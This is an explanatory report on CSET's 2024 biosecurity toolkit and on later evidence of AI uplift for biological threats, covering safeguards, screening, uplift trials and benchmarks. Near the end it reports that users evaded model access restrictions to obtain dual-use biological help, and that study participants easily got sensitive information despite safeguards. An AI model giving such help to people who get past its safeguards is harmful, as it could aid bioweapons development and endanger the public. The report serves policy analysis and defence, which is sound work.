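# CSET's "Anticipating Biological Risk" toolkit and the assessment of AI-enabled biological threats

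## What is the CSET toolkit, and why was it written?

*Anticipating Biological Risk: A Toolkit for Strategic Biosecurity Policy* is a policy paper about how pathogens and toxins come to harm people and what a government can do at each step. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University, published it on December 3, 2024. Steph Batalis wrote it for policymakers in Washington. She is a CSET research fellow with a doctorate in biochemistry and molecular biology, according to her CSET profile. CSET also cited the toolkit that month in *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models*, its reply to a request for advice from the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body.

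Batalis's central claim is that policymakers should layer safeguards along the whole process that leads to harm, with limits on AI models as "one tool in a larger safety toolkit". She distinguishes AI-agnostic risks, which exist without AI, from AI-enhanced risks, which AI enables or increases. Limits on AI models address only the second kind, but checks on who buys sensitive laboratory materials address both, because they apply whether or not the buyer used AI.

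Batalis traces two routes to harm. A malicious actor could deliberately make and release a pathogen or toxin, or scientists doing legitimate research could have an accident. Biosecurity aims to prevent theft and deliberate misuse, while biosafety aims to prevent accidental exposure or release. The routes overlap because biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge, materials and methods can be used for good or harm. She divides the path into a Planning and Design phase, done on paper or on a screen, and a Physical Execution phase, in the laboratory and beyond. For each step, she lists safeguards that might work there, which she calls policy options.

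### Warnings, doubts and an executive order

When Batalis took up the subject, AI companies were warning that their own products might soon help people build biological weapons. The best-known warning came on July 25, 2023, when Anthropic's chief executive testified to a Senate subcommittee. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, said that Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI systems could fill in the harder steps of building such weapons. Existing systems could fill in some of them, "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that, if the trend continued, systems would fill in all the missing pieces within two or three years unless developers added safeguards. He only outlined the findings and offered senators a private briefing on the rest.

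Specialists disagreed about how seriously to take this. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) quoted Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who had interviewed former weapons scientists from the Soviet and American programs. In her view, each stage of a weapons project needs its own specialists, and a model cannot supply tacit knowledge, which people gain only by working in a laboratory. Rocco Casagrande was more worried. His firm, Gryphon Scientific, had spent over 150 hours probing Anthropic's chatbot for harmful biological information, and he found the models better at science than he had expected.

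Neither camp had good ways to measure the risk. In one early exercise, students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots, which named candidate pandemic pathogens and suggested ways to obtain them. But the Oxford researcher Jonas Sandbrink pointed out in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) that no comparison group attempted the same task with only the internet. The exercise therefore could not show uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources alone.

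*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reports that media coverage of the warnings, often featuring company and think-tank chiefs, still led to government activity. The most important result for the toolkit was Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order required developers of the most capable general models to report on their training and safety tests, including any tests of whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop or acquire biological weapons. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the requirement covered most models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23. Biden also asked the Department of Homeland Security for a report on AI and chemical,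 biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and had the Pentagon commission a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity. Two days after the signing, Semafor noted, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions".

The order also covered the synthetic DNA and RNA that laboratories buy from commercial makers. In synthesis screening, a maker checks both the order and the customer. Customer screening involves confirming the buyer's identity and checking that the buyer and the intended use are legitimate. Makers had until then screened voluntarily. Under the order, researchers with federal money would have to buy from makers that screen. In CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, a post from November 2023, Batalis and her colleague Vikram Venkatram welcomed the rule, which experts had been urging for nearly two decades, but considered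 it limited because a lone attacker is unlikely to be working on a federal grant.

In the spring of 2024, the White House science office issued the screening framework that the order called for. It also issued the DURC/PEPP Policy, which covers federally funded dual-use research of concern and work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Batalis relied on both documents and the executive order in the toolkit. The order was revoked on January 20, 2025, seven weeks after the toolkit came out, according to a note to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

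### The 2023 explainer

The toolkit started from a shorter paper, *AI and Biorisk*, which Batalis had published a year earlier, in December 2023. In it, she asked what harm people could already do without AI and what AI tools would change. She sorted users into the scientifically naive, who have at most very basic scientific knowledge or laboratory experience, and the scientifically knowledgeable, who understand the concepts and techniques. She sorted tools into chatbots, which answer questions in ordinary language, and biological design tools (BDTs), which are AI models that help design molecules or other biological elements. She also separated known pathogens and toxins from new or modified ones.

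The division between tools came from Sandbrink, who had introduced the term "biological design tools" earlier that year. He expected language models to put existing capabilities within reach of more people, and BDTs to raise the ceiling on the harm that a sophisticated group could do. Batalis crossed his division with the user's expertise and the novelty of the threat, and reached these conclusions:

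| User and threat | Without AI | With a chatbot | With a BDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive user, known agent | Can find the information; lack of laboratory skill may prevent success | Easier information-gathering; advantage over an internet search unclear | Unlikely to use the tool successfully |
| Naive user, new or modified agent | Less likely, because it takes deeper knowledge | Possible source of ideas, though a known agent remains likelier | Unlikely to use the tool successfully |
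| Knowledgeable user, known agent | Already able to produce it | Faster routine work, same core abilities | Possible gains in production or in avoiding screening |
| Knowledgeable user, new or modified agent | Already able to modify agents | Possible source of ideas, same core abilities | Potentially the greatest effect on risk |

Naive users gained little from BDTs in 2023 because they had to pick a biological target, choose a suitable model, set it up, judge its output, and then make and test the result in a laboratory. Batalis wrote that this would change with a chatbot that could take a request in plain language, run the design tool and explain the output. The early versions she reviewed handled some tasks but could not take a beginner through the whole process.

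She was less sure about chatbots, and could not say whether their answers were complete or accurate enough to create a real danger. But she thought the mere belief that chatbots lower the barrier could attract people who had assumed that bioweapons were out of their reach. A month later, staff at the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a congressional commission, adapted her comparison and made it starker. The table in NSCEB's *Risks of AIxBio* (2024) lists the risk from experts with language models and from amateurs with BDTs as "None of concern currently". For amateurs with language models, the only risk it lists is that novices might wrongly believe they knew everything they needed.

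The explainer's main argument is that people could misuse biology without AI, so a policy aimed only at AI would leave older gaps open. As evidence, Batalis lists where beginners already learn the underlying science. More than 237,000 American students took the Advanced Placement Biology exam in 2022, and over 75,000 people have competed in iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology. Biomanufacturing workers learn much of the same material in certificate courses, and much of it is free online. Experts can draw on their own training and the published literature.

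This evidence is weaker than her headline that biorisk is already possible without AI "even for non-experts". Courses and videos show that information is easy to find. But producing a biological agent also takes laboratory experience, as Batalis cautions, and many of the sources she lists give no hands-on training. That gap could stop a novice from succeeding. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) later drew a similar distinction in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, concluding that uplift exists but mainly affects digital tasks. Her argument also doesn't show how much AI adds, since someone who could manage without a tool may still work faster or succeed more often with it.

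Batalis limited the explainer to the tools available in fall 2023 and did not explore what more capable ones might do. She therefore disagreed with Amodei less than it seems. Neither claimed that the chatbots of 2023 could reliably guide an attacker, and Amodei was alarmed about the systems of 2025 and 2026.

Batalis discussed accidents only briefly in the explainer, noting that a chatbot might leave out a safety precaution or that a BDT's design might turn out more dangerous in a living system than its user intended. In the toolkit, she gave accidents their own route. She also adopted "AI-enabled biological tool" as a broad term for all models trained on biological data, because some of them don't design anything and may, for example, only predict a protein's structure.

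### The four findings

By setting existing and proposed safeguards against the steps that lead to harm, Batalis arrived at four key findings:

- Some safeguards apply to both deliberate misuse and legitimate research, while others fit only one of the two.
- Oversight of research works mainly through federal funding, which leaves gaps in both regulation and visibility for research with other sources of money.
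- Responsibility for biosafety, biosecurity and biodefense lies with many departments and agencies, which need to coordinate better.
- Oversight would benefit from a biological risk framework that defines clearly and specifically which outcomes are concerning.

All four findings would hold even if AI had never been used in biology. The finding about funding extends Batalis and Venkatram's earlier point about lone attackers and federal grants. The finding about a risk framework bears most directly on AI, because evaluators must decide what counts as dangerous before they can test a model for dangerous biological output. It also repeats Batalis's complaint in the explainer that the existing rules on risky pathogen research did not adequately define the characteristics that made research risky.

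For the toolkit, Batalis gathered recommendations that other experts had made in government reports, think-tank papers and journal articles. She mapped each to the step where it would apply and noted the difficulties it raises. Her own contribution is the map and the gaps it exposes, and the toolkit contains no new experiments. She does not rank the options or estimate how much risk each would remove, and she leaves policymakers to decide which to use, if any. The toolkit covers only human pathogens and toxins. It excludes plant and animal diseases, human genetic engineering and environmental harm, and Batalis describes this narrow scope as a limitation for later researchers to correct.

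## How does the toolkit trace the path from an idea to biological harm?

Batalis divides the path into eight stages, three in Planning and Design and five in Physical Execution. Exposure becomes possible only in the second phase, when someone handles a real pathogen or toxin. Batalis links ten policy options to the stages, and most of the options contain several narrower measures.

| Stage | Policy option | Route it addresses |
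|---|---|---|
| 1. Ideation or hypothesis | Better detection and tracing of biological agents, as a deterrent | Misuse |
| 2. Research planning | Safeguards on AI models | — |
| 2. Research planning | Biosafety and biosecurity training for researchers | Accidents |
| 3. Funding | Safety and reporting conditions on grants | — |
| 4. Acquiring materials | Monitoring or restricting certain materials | Both |
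| 5. Physical handling | Monitoring or restricting research services | — |
| 6. Release and exposure | Intelligence and law enforcement | Misuse |
| 6. Release and exposure | Stronger laboratory biosafety | Accidents |
| 7. Potential spread | Pandemic and public health preparedness | Both |
| 8. Published findings | Limits on hazardous information | Misuse of legitimate research |

A dash marks an option whose wording does not settle which route it addresses.

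### From the idea to the grant

At the first stage, an attacker decides to pursue a weapon or a scientist forms a hypothesis. The safeguard here is deterrence through biosurveillance, which detects disease-causing agents quickly, and bioattribution, which traces an agent to its source. Someone who expects an attack to fail, or expects to get caught, may never start. Batalis reports that experts consider American surveillance fragmented and short of good detection technology. She lists proposals for sharing data between agencies, building reference databases for tracing, and supporting the UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating alleged attacks. These capabilities deter only people who know about them, so the government has to show what it can do.

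Research planning covers finding information, writing a protocol and sometimes designing changes to a pathogen or toxin. Safeguards at this stage include those on AI models and training for researchers at every level to think about biosafety and biosecurity while they are still designing an experiment, when changes are easy to make.

The third stage, funding, is the government's main way to influence legitimate research. Scientists at universities and nonprofits usually apply for grants, which require them to disclose the planned work and show that their laboratory can do it safely. Funders can reject anyone who won't comply, but these requirements don't affect people who don't seek grants. Batalis suggests that private funders add their own safety reviews, and cites the International Bio Funders Compact, a voluntary effort to help them do so.

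### Checking customers and orders

Physical Execution begins with acquiring equipment, supplies and biological materials. Batalis presents customer screening as a general tool that could apply to AI models, sensitive datasets and laboratory services as well as materials.

Checking each customer's identity, credentials and purpose takes time and money, and the result depends partly on whom the provider considers a legitimate customer. There are many research institutions, and scientists often move between them. A startup or a small foreign institute may look suspicious just because it is unknown. Providers also lack guidance on what counts as concerning use. Some experts have proposed a central verification service, which would spare each provider the work and could detect worrying patterns in a customer's dealings with several companies.

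In synthesis screening, the maker also checks the order itself for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA that come from regulated agents or could otherwise help a pathogen or toxin cause harm. A September 2024 revision to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) clarified that makers should assess every customer's identity and verify the legitimacy of anyone ordering a sequence of concern.

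Deciding which sequences belong in that group is hard. When Batalis wrote, makers were screening against fairly short lists of regulated pathogens, and the framework called for them to look more widely by 2026. But a sequence may be harmless in one use and dangerous in another, and the functions of many sequences are unknown. Software that predicts function could help, though someone would still have to decide how harmful a sequence must look, and how confident the prediction must be, before the maker flags the order. A lower threshold would catch more dangerous orders but also delay harmless research.

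Screening also has gaps in coverage. The executive order's rule applied to federally funded buyers, so a maker could decline to screen and give up those customers. Laboratories share materials with one another after buying them, so a check on the buyer may not cover the eventual user. Batalis proposes wider screening requirements and better rules for sharing, but warns against relying on synthesis screening to prevent every biological risk.

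### In the laboratory and beyond

Physical handling covers a scientist's experiments and an attacker's production of an agent. Scientists can do this work themselves or pay someone else to. Cloud laboratories, for example, run experiments for remote customers on automated equipment. Batalis found that they were not obliged to meet biosecurity requirements, although many of the leading companies had adopted their own. She suggests screening customers, having a person approve each experiment, and keeping records that investigators could use.

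At the release and exposure stage, deliberate attacks and accidents need different safeguards. Once an attacker has prepared an agent, stopping the attack depends mainly on intelligence agencies or the police finding out in time. Experts have therefore proposed a National Intelligence Manager for Biological Threats, who would combine information from many agencies. Preventing accidents depends on containment and on the people who maintain it. Batalis notes that institutional biosafety officers often lack resources even as their duties grow. She also suggests no-fault reporting of accidents and near-accidents, because evidence about how containment fails would help laboratories design better precautions.

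Once an infection starts to spread, its origin matters less, because diagnostic tests, treatments, vaccines and secure medical supply chains help against attacks, accidents and natural outbreaks alike. Unlike most of the other measures, these would be worth having even if nobody ever misused biology.

At the last stage, a safe and responsible experiment can still produce findings that help an attacker, so one project's final stage can inform another's planning stage. Journals handle such findings differently, and their policies can be vague. Batalis suggests common standards for publishers, including the preprint servers where scientists post papers before peer review. She also suggests wider use of the DURC/PEPP Policy's accompanying guidance, which helps researchers weigh the risks and benefits of sharing a result. But withholding details makes it harder for other scientists to check the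 work and build on it.

### Whom did the rules bind in December 2024?

Many of these options build on existing federal oversight, so their reach depends on whom that oversight covers. Batalis describes five mechanisms in a box near the start of the toolkit:

- The NIH Guidelines, from the National Institutes of Health, require a local biosafety committee to review work with synthetic DNA and RNA or with recombinant molecules, which scientists make by joining pieces of genetic material.
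- The DURC/PEPP Policy requires institutions and federal funders to assess the risks and benefits of especially sensitive research.
- The Federal Select Agent Program regulates who may possess, use or transfer certain high-risk pathogens and toxins.
- The executive order on AI and its screening framework set the buying rule for synthetic DNA and RNA.
- *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, or BMBL, is a federal manual of safe practice.

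Suppose a university laboratory has an NIH grant to study a pathogen on the select agent list, uses recombinant DNA, and buys some of its DNA from a commercial maker. A company with no federal funding uses its own money to do similar work on unlisted pathogens.

| Mechanism | University project | Company |
|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines | Binding, as a condition of NIH support | Not binding |
| DURC/PEPP Policy | Not yet; due to begin May 6, 2025 | Not binding |
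| Federal Select Agent Program | Binding by law | Not binding, as it holds no listed agents |
| Executive order and screening framework | Buying rule not yet in effect; due April 26, 2025 | Not binding |
| BMBL | Binding only if the grant requires it | Guidance only |

So two of the five certainly bound the university, a third might have, and none bound the company. Two of the five had yet to take effect, though Batalis writes as if all were operating. The United States Government (2024) issued the DURC/PEPP Policy on May 6, 2024, and gave institutions a year to prepare, during which older policies on dual-use and pandemic-pathogen research still applied. A grace period also delayed the buying rule until April 2025 (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Customers*, 2025). The company was still subject to some other regulation. Wolinetz (2024), testifying to a Senate committee, pointed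 to export controls, workplace safety requirements, and state and local rules.

The example also shows that the funding gap is narrower than Batalis suggests when she writes that the select agent program is the only one of the five to reach beyond federally funded research. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, the Guidelines cover all research of this type at any organization that receives NIH support for it, including projects funded by others. An organization that breaks the rules can lose its awards. A privately funded project at a large research university will therefore often come before a biosafety committee.

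The gap is widest at organizations that take no federal money. Even the new DURC/PEPP Policy would only have "strongly encouraged" them to set up oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) cites an estimate by Gryphon Scientific that roughly a quarter of American research on human pathogens may take place in the private sector. The gap could therefore be large, but how dangerous it is remains unclear because we don't know how much of that research would count as sensitive under the policy.

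### Why layering could work

Batalis assigns no probabilities to her stages. A model by Matthew Walsh, a Johns Hopkins researcher who reviewed the toolkit before publication, makes the case for layering easier to follow. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) treats a deliberate attack as a chain of six steps, each with its own chance of success. In the simplest version, the attack succeeds only if every step succeeds.

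Here is that version with invented numbers. If an attacker has a one-in-two chance at each step, the chance of completing all six is:

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/64

A total chance of 1/64 is about 1.6 percent. A safeguard that halves the chance at one step, from 1/2 to 1/4, also halves the total, to 1/128. A second, equally strong safeguard at another step reduces it to 1/256. Neither safeguard is strong alone, since an attacker still gets through each protected step one time in four. Together they remove three quarters of the risk, whichever two steps they protect.

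This calculation treats the steps as independent, but real attackers differ in skill. Suppose half of them are experts with a 9/10 chance at every step and half are beginners with a 1/10 chance, so the average at each step is still 1/2. An expert completes all six steps about 53 percent of the time, and a beginner does so one time in a million. The overall success rate is about 27 percent, roughly 17 times the original 1/64. A safeguard that stopped only the beginners would barely change that rate.

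A tool that helps with several steps causes a similar problem. Raising the chance from 1/2 to 3/4 at one step would increase the original overall chance by half. Doing the same at three steps would more than triple it, to 27/512. Anyone who assessed the tool one step at a time could easily miss the combined effect.

Safeguards can also fail together. The NIH Guidelines, the DURC/PEPP Policy and the DNA buying rule all depend on federal money, so none of them applies to the company in the example. The central customer verification service would carry a similar risk, because one mistake there could affect every provider that relied on it.

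Walsh adds that the chance of success and the scale of the harm depend on each other. A more dangerous agent may be harder to acquire, and a more serious outbreak may bring a stronger public health response. The data needed to calculate real probabilities do not exist, and collecting some of it would mean creating dangerous agents just to test a prediction, which he argues nobody should do. He instead rates each step's chance of success as low, medium or high, and stresses that the ratings are his own judgment. He rates the physical steps as less likely to succeed than the planning steps, and concludes that AI's effect on the physical steps may matter more. This makes sense, because AI can't make a step much easier if most people can already complete it.

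The six-step chain does not fit accidents, because nobody is trying to complete the steps. For accidents, the layers are barriers such as training, equipment and building design, and harm follows when enough of them fail. The chain also can't simply include all eight of Batalis's stages, because publication is not a step an attacker has to complete.

### Weak points in the design

Batalis draws the stages as a straight line for simplicity but acknowledges that real projects repeat steps, turn back or follow a different order. She argues that the safeguards apply regardless, and they do, but repetition changes how well they work. If the attacker in the first example could try each step twice, the chance of passing each one would rise from one in two to three in four, and the chance of completing them all would rise from under 2 percent to about 18 percent. Each new attempt also gives anyone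 monitoring orders or laboratory use another chance to notice.

The lack of any ranking is a bigger problem for the toolkit's intended readers. An official with a limited budget cannot tell from the map whether to pay for more biosafety officers or better DNA screening. The choice gets harder as safeguards accumulate. In the example, the first safeguard took 1/128 off the total and the second only 1/256, yet the second might burden researchers just as much.

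Batalis also leaves the difference between state and non-state attackers for later work, although it affects most of the stages. A government with its own laboratories and suppliers has little reason to worry about customer screening or grant conditions. It may worry more about bioattribution, since other countries could punish it if they traced an attack to it. Batalis focuses on human pathogens and toxins, but some of the rules she describes are broader. The DURC/PEPP Policy, for example, also addresses threats to crops, animals and the environment.

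An incomplete safeguard can still be worth having. Batalis makes this point with lists of regulated pathogens, which omit unknown and future agents. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service object that a list "assumes that we already know what to worry about". Batalis accepts this limitation but argues that an imperfect list reduces risk compared with no oversight, so the country should use what is feasible now while it develops something better. The arithmetic supports her argument, provided that the safeguard also hinders capable attackers. Her argument would be weaker if officials trusted the list so much that they neglected the other layers.

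She is more cautious about the burden on research, because any restriction on information, materials or experiments can also slow legitimate work. She thinks this may be acceptable when the effect on useful research is small or the possible harm is especially severe, and that officials should ask researchers how a rule would affect them before deciding. The DURC/PEPP Policy had already raised the issue. Its list of sensitive agents includes everything on the select agent list, which had 68 entries in August 2024, while the 2014 policy covered 15. COGR, an association of research universities, objected that the new policy "vastly expands" what institutions and agencies must review and adds substantial burdens. The Congressional Research Service also reports the argument that stricter rules could push research into countries with looser oversight. If that happened, the risk would remain, and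 American regulators would have less control over it.

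## What does the toolkit say AI changes, and does later evidence agree?

Batalis places AI at three points on the path to harm. Chatbots can help people gather information, AI-enabled biological tools can help them design something, and AI agents can run laboratory equipment. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to plan and carry out a series of actions.

Batalis thinks beginners may prefer to gather information from a chatbot because it is conversational and seems easy to use. Much of that information is available elsewhere, though, as she had argued in the explainer. She also counts a chatbot's advice on how to deploy a weapon as information-gathering, even though an attacker would act on it much later.

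Biological design is an optional step. Scientists have modified pathogens for decades without AI, usually to understand them or to develop vaccines. An AI-enabled biological tool predicts which changes would produce the result a user wants. The user still has to know what to ask for, so Batalis expects people to combine these tools with their own expertise.

Researchers had already shown AI agents controlling automated laboratory equipment for chemical synthesis. Batalis judged that this kind of misuse was more realistic in chemistry than in biology, where the work involves more varied steps and requires keeping cells alive. She would rely on both model safeguards, which cover the AI, and checks on materials, which cover the equipment and supplies.

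AI can also help defenders. Batalis suggests using it to spot outbreaks, predict the impact of new strains, speed up the design of antibodies and vaccines, and improve distribution. DNA makers could use it to recognize dangerous orders. A rule that slowed biological AI in general would therefore slow some defenses too.

### Nine safeguards for AI models

Batalis lists five safeguards for the development of a model and four for its use:

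| Stage | Safeguard | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Train developers in biosafety and biosecurity | Voluntary training may miss those who most need it |
| Development | Restrict what chatbots discuss | Developers may draw the line in different places, and determined users may get past it |
| Development | Remove some dual-use data from training | The same data have legitimate uses, and removing them may weaken the model |
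| Development | Screen who gets sensitive data and large-scale computing | Capable specialized models may need less computing power |
| Development | Test models before release | Evaluators had no standard definition of a biological risk in October 2024 |
| Use | Control who can use a model | Even general tools can be misused, so it is unclear which ones need controls |
| Use | Monitor how people use it | The developer has to host the model |
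| Use | Set up ways to report harm | Reports come only after something has gone wrong |
| Use | Keep studying risks and safeguards | The work needs lasting funding |

Batalis does not name a specific difficulty with developer training, harm reporting or continuing research, so those three entries are inferences from how the safeguards would work.

Several of the nine work only if the developer keeps control of the model. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can see requests, refuse them and ban users. A developer can't do this with copies that people download and run themselves. Many biological tools are open because academic groups built them. These groups value openness, partly because it lets other scientists check their work, and they often can't afford to host a secure service. Batalis notes that these groups might need money and staff if the government required closed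 models.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives later figures on the size of this gap. One survey it cites found that only 3 percent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Another study rated 23 percent of the highest-performing tools as having high misuse potential, and 61.5 percent of those, or about 14 percent of the top tools, were fully open source. Some of that overlap comes from the rating itself, which took accessibility into account. The report also finds that safeguards for specialized tools tend to lag behind those for general models, and that many have had little testing.

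### Why harm and usefulness are hard to separate

A chatbot can refuse to discuss past biological attacks and remain useful for nearly everything else. Biological tools are harder to restrict because the same ability often makes them both useful and dangerous.

On the day the toolkit came out, Batalis and Venkatram (2024), in *RFI Response*, gave the US AI Safety Institute the example of a model that makes proteins more stable. The physics of stability is the same for an ordinary research protein, a medicine and a toxin, so a model that can stabilize research proteins and medicines can also stabilize toxins. Removing its ability to stabilize proteins would defeat its purpose.

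This also makes safety tests hard to interpret. If a model fails to design a harmful molecule, it may be safe, or it may just be bad at designing molecules. An evaluator also has to test the model on harmless molecules to find out which is true.

Batalis and Venkatram warned that removing training data can backfire too, because a model trained without a whole class of molecules might be unable to recognize and avoid them. They thought it might be possible to define a small set of especially risky data, but encouraged the institute to promote good biological data rather than limit it. This is a firmer position than the toolkit's, which lists removing data as one of nine options.

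### Is the model capable, and is it useful?

Batalis and Venkatram also explained how to assess what a model adds to the risk. An evaluator can ask whether a model can produce a certain output, or whether that output is useful to a malicious actor. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, test capability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model would be useful in practice. To find that out, evaluators need to watch people use it, as they do in uplift studies.

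A model lowers the barrier to misuse if it makes a harmful task quicker or easier, and it raises the ceiling if it lets an attacker produce something more dangerous. A trial with beginners can show that a model lowers the barrier, but not what an expert might achieve with it.

### The first trials

RAND, an American policy research organization, published the best-known early study in January 2024. Walsh (2024) described it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. RAND asked 15 groups of three people to each plan an attack in one of four scenarios. Every group had the internet, and in each scenario two groups also had a chatbot, each a different one. Expert graders found no statistically significant difference between the plans made with and without chatbots, and judged none of them likely to succeed. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of such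 an attack.

Partway through the study, RAND added a group with a lot of experience using language models. It scored almost twice as high as the comparable groups, which suggested to RAND that who was on a team mattered more than whether the team had a model.

Walsh thought that RAND's public conclusions went too far. With so few groups, only a large effect would have been statistically significant, and the study covered only planning. He made similar points about an OpenAI study in which individuals looked for the key information for a single scenario. OpenAI reported "at most a mild uplift" from GPT-4, but the difference would have been statistically significant without a correction that critics disputed. So even in early 2024, the evidence did not rule out that chatbots made a difference.

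### Stronger results on a screen

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human trials and shows how Anthropic's results changed. Its 2024 trial with 30 experts found no significant uplift, and a laboratory trial with eight people, reported in 2025, found no evidence of any. Anthropic then tested Claude Opus 4, also in 2025, in a trial that used stand-ins for the work of acquiring a weapon. Participants with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet, and participants with Sonnet 4, a smaller model, scored 1.70 times as high.

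Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards and called this a precaution. The company had not shown that the model crossed its danger threshold, but could no longer rule that out. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also added safeguards to some of their models that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study in which 57 novices worked on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. They spent up to 13 hours on the longest set. Some could use several leading models, and others had only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87).

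The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. This comparison is rough, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which means many participants did not get the most out of the models. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

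Benchmark results support the same conclusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of specialists on practical virology questions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that the best models score about 52 percent on a version of that test, compared with about 22 percent for experts. It also cites an Anthropic test of biological design in which the company's Mythos model outscored three quarters of the human participants. That result is relevant to the ceiling as well as the barrier, because Batalis expected specialized tools to matter most in design.

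### A trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such gains carry over to physical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that modeled parts of making a virus. The main outcome was whether participants finished the three core tasks.

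Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant, but with only nine successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62.

The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group to finish, far more than did. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. They had all underestimated how hard the laboratory work would be, with or without AI.

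There were signs of a smaller benefit. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. On one core task, 69 percent succeeded with models and 55 percent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The team later added an analysis combining all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was wide, from 0.74 to 2.62.

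Participants' experience helps explain the modest result. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because watching someone work teaches manual skills better than reading does. The models often got details wrong, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may benefit more, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

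Zhang's team found much more uplift than Hong's, probably because the two teams tested different types of task. In the toolkit's terms, AI helped more with Planning and Design than with Physical Execution. The difference can't be due to better models, because the teams used overlapping sets of mid-2025 models.

The trial was easier than a real project in one respect, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire materials or set anything up. But newer models might help more, and the researchers caution against using their results to estimate the worst case for the most advanced systems.

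Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a newer and narrower trial, a small study in which novices planned a hypothetical project with either Beam, the developer's new model, or Kimi K3, a competing one. The study involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant. Comparing a new model with an existing one shows how much releasing the new model would add to the risk, but not how much AI helps overall. If every developer made only this comparison, small increases could add up to a large one without any single trial revealing it.

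### AI agents and laboratory robots

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models as AI agents on three computer-based molecular biology tasks. It compared the models with biologists who had doctorates or equivalent experience and could spend up to five hours on each task without AI. Every model beat the median expert on all three tasks.

The tasks also required programming, and some of the experts' mistakes were programming errors. Their average scores were low, between 0.20 and 0.33 out of 1. The comparison therefore shows that AI agents are good at combining biology with software, but it doesn't show that they are better biologists than the experts. The agents did worst on the task that required the most original reasoning.

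The team also ran one model's code on a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA correctly in all three experiments. A person helped by describing the setup to the model and passing error messages back to it.

AI agents can also operate specialized biological tools for their users. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools Preliminary Risks and Considerations* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, warns that combining the two may create capabilities that evaluators would miss by testing each alone. There has been little research on how much this combination helps beginners, so the effect is still unclear.

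### Attempted misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives some evidence of who is trying to use these models for dangerous work, which trials can't show. It describes five cases from the previous months in which people used the company's models for biological research that could support weapons development. The users had evaded access restrictions and tried to obscure the purpose of their work. Anthropic blocked some requests and banned the accounts it found, but its models assisted with other work.

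The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. It says the cases show that state-linked researchers want to use its models for dual-use work, but do not show an imminent threat. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, was more alarmed. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he called them "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading models.

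Anthropic's evidence supports the narrower reading. The same research might lead to a vaccine, a weapon or an accident, and the published details don't show what the scientists intended. The cases also don't measure uplift, since nobody knows what the scientists would have achieved without AI. They do show that trials with beginners leave out an important group of users. Anthropic proposes checking that users are legitimate and keeping enough data to detect misuse, which is close to Batalis's safeguards for models in use.

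### How much do models help now?

The argument that models already provide substantial help rests on the Opus 4 trial, Zhang's study and the benchmarks. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts. Seventy percent thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will do so within two to three years. They saw the main danger as a lower barrier for less skilled actors and states.

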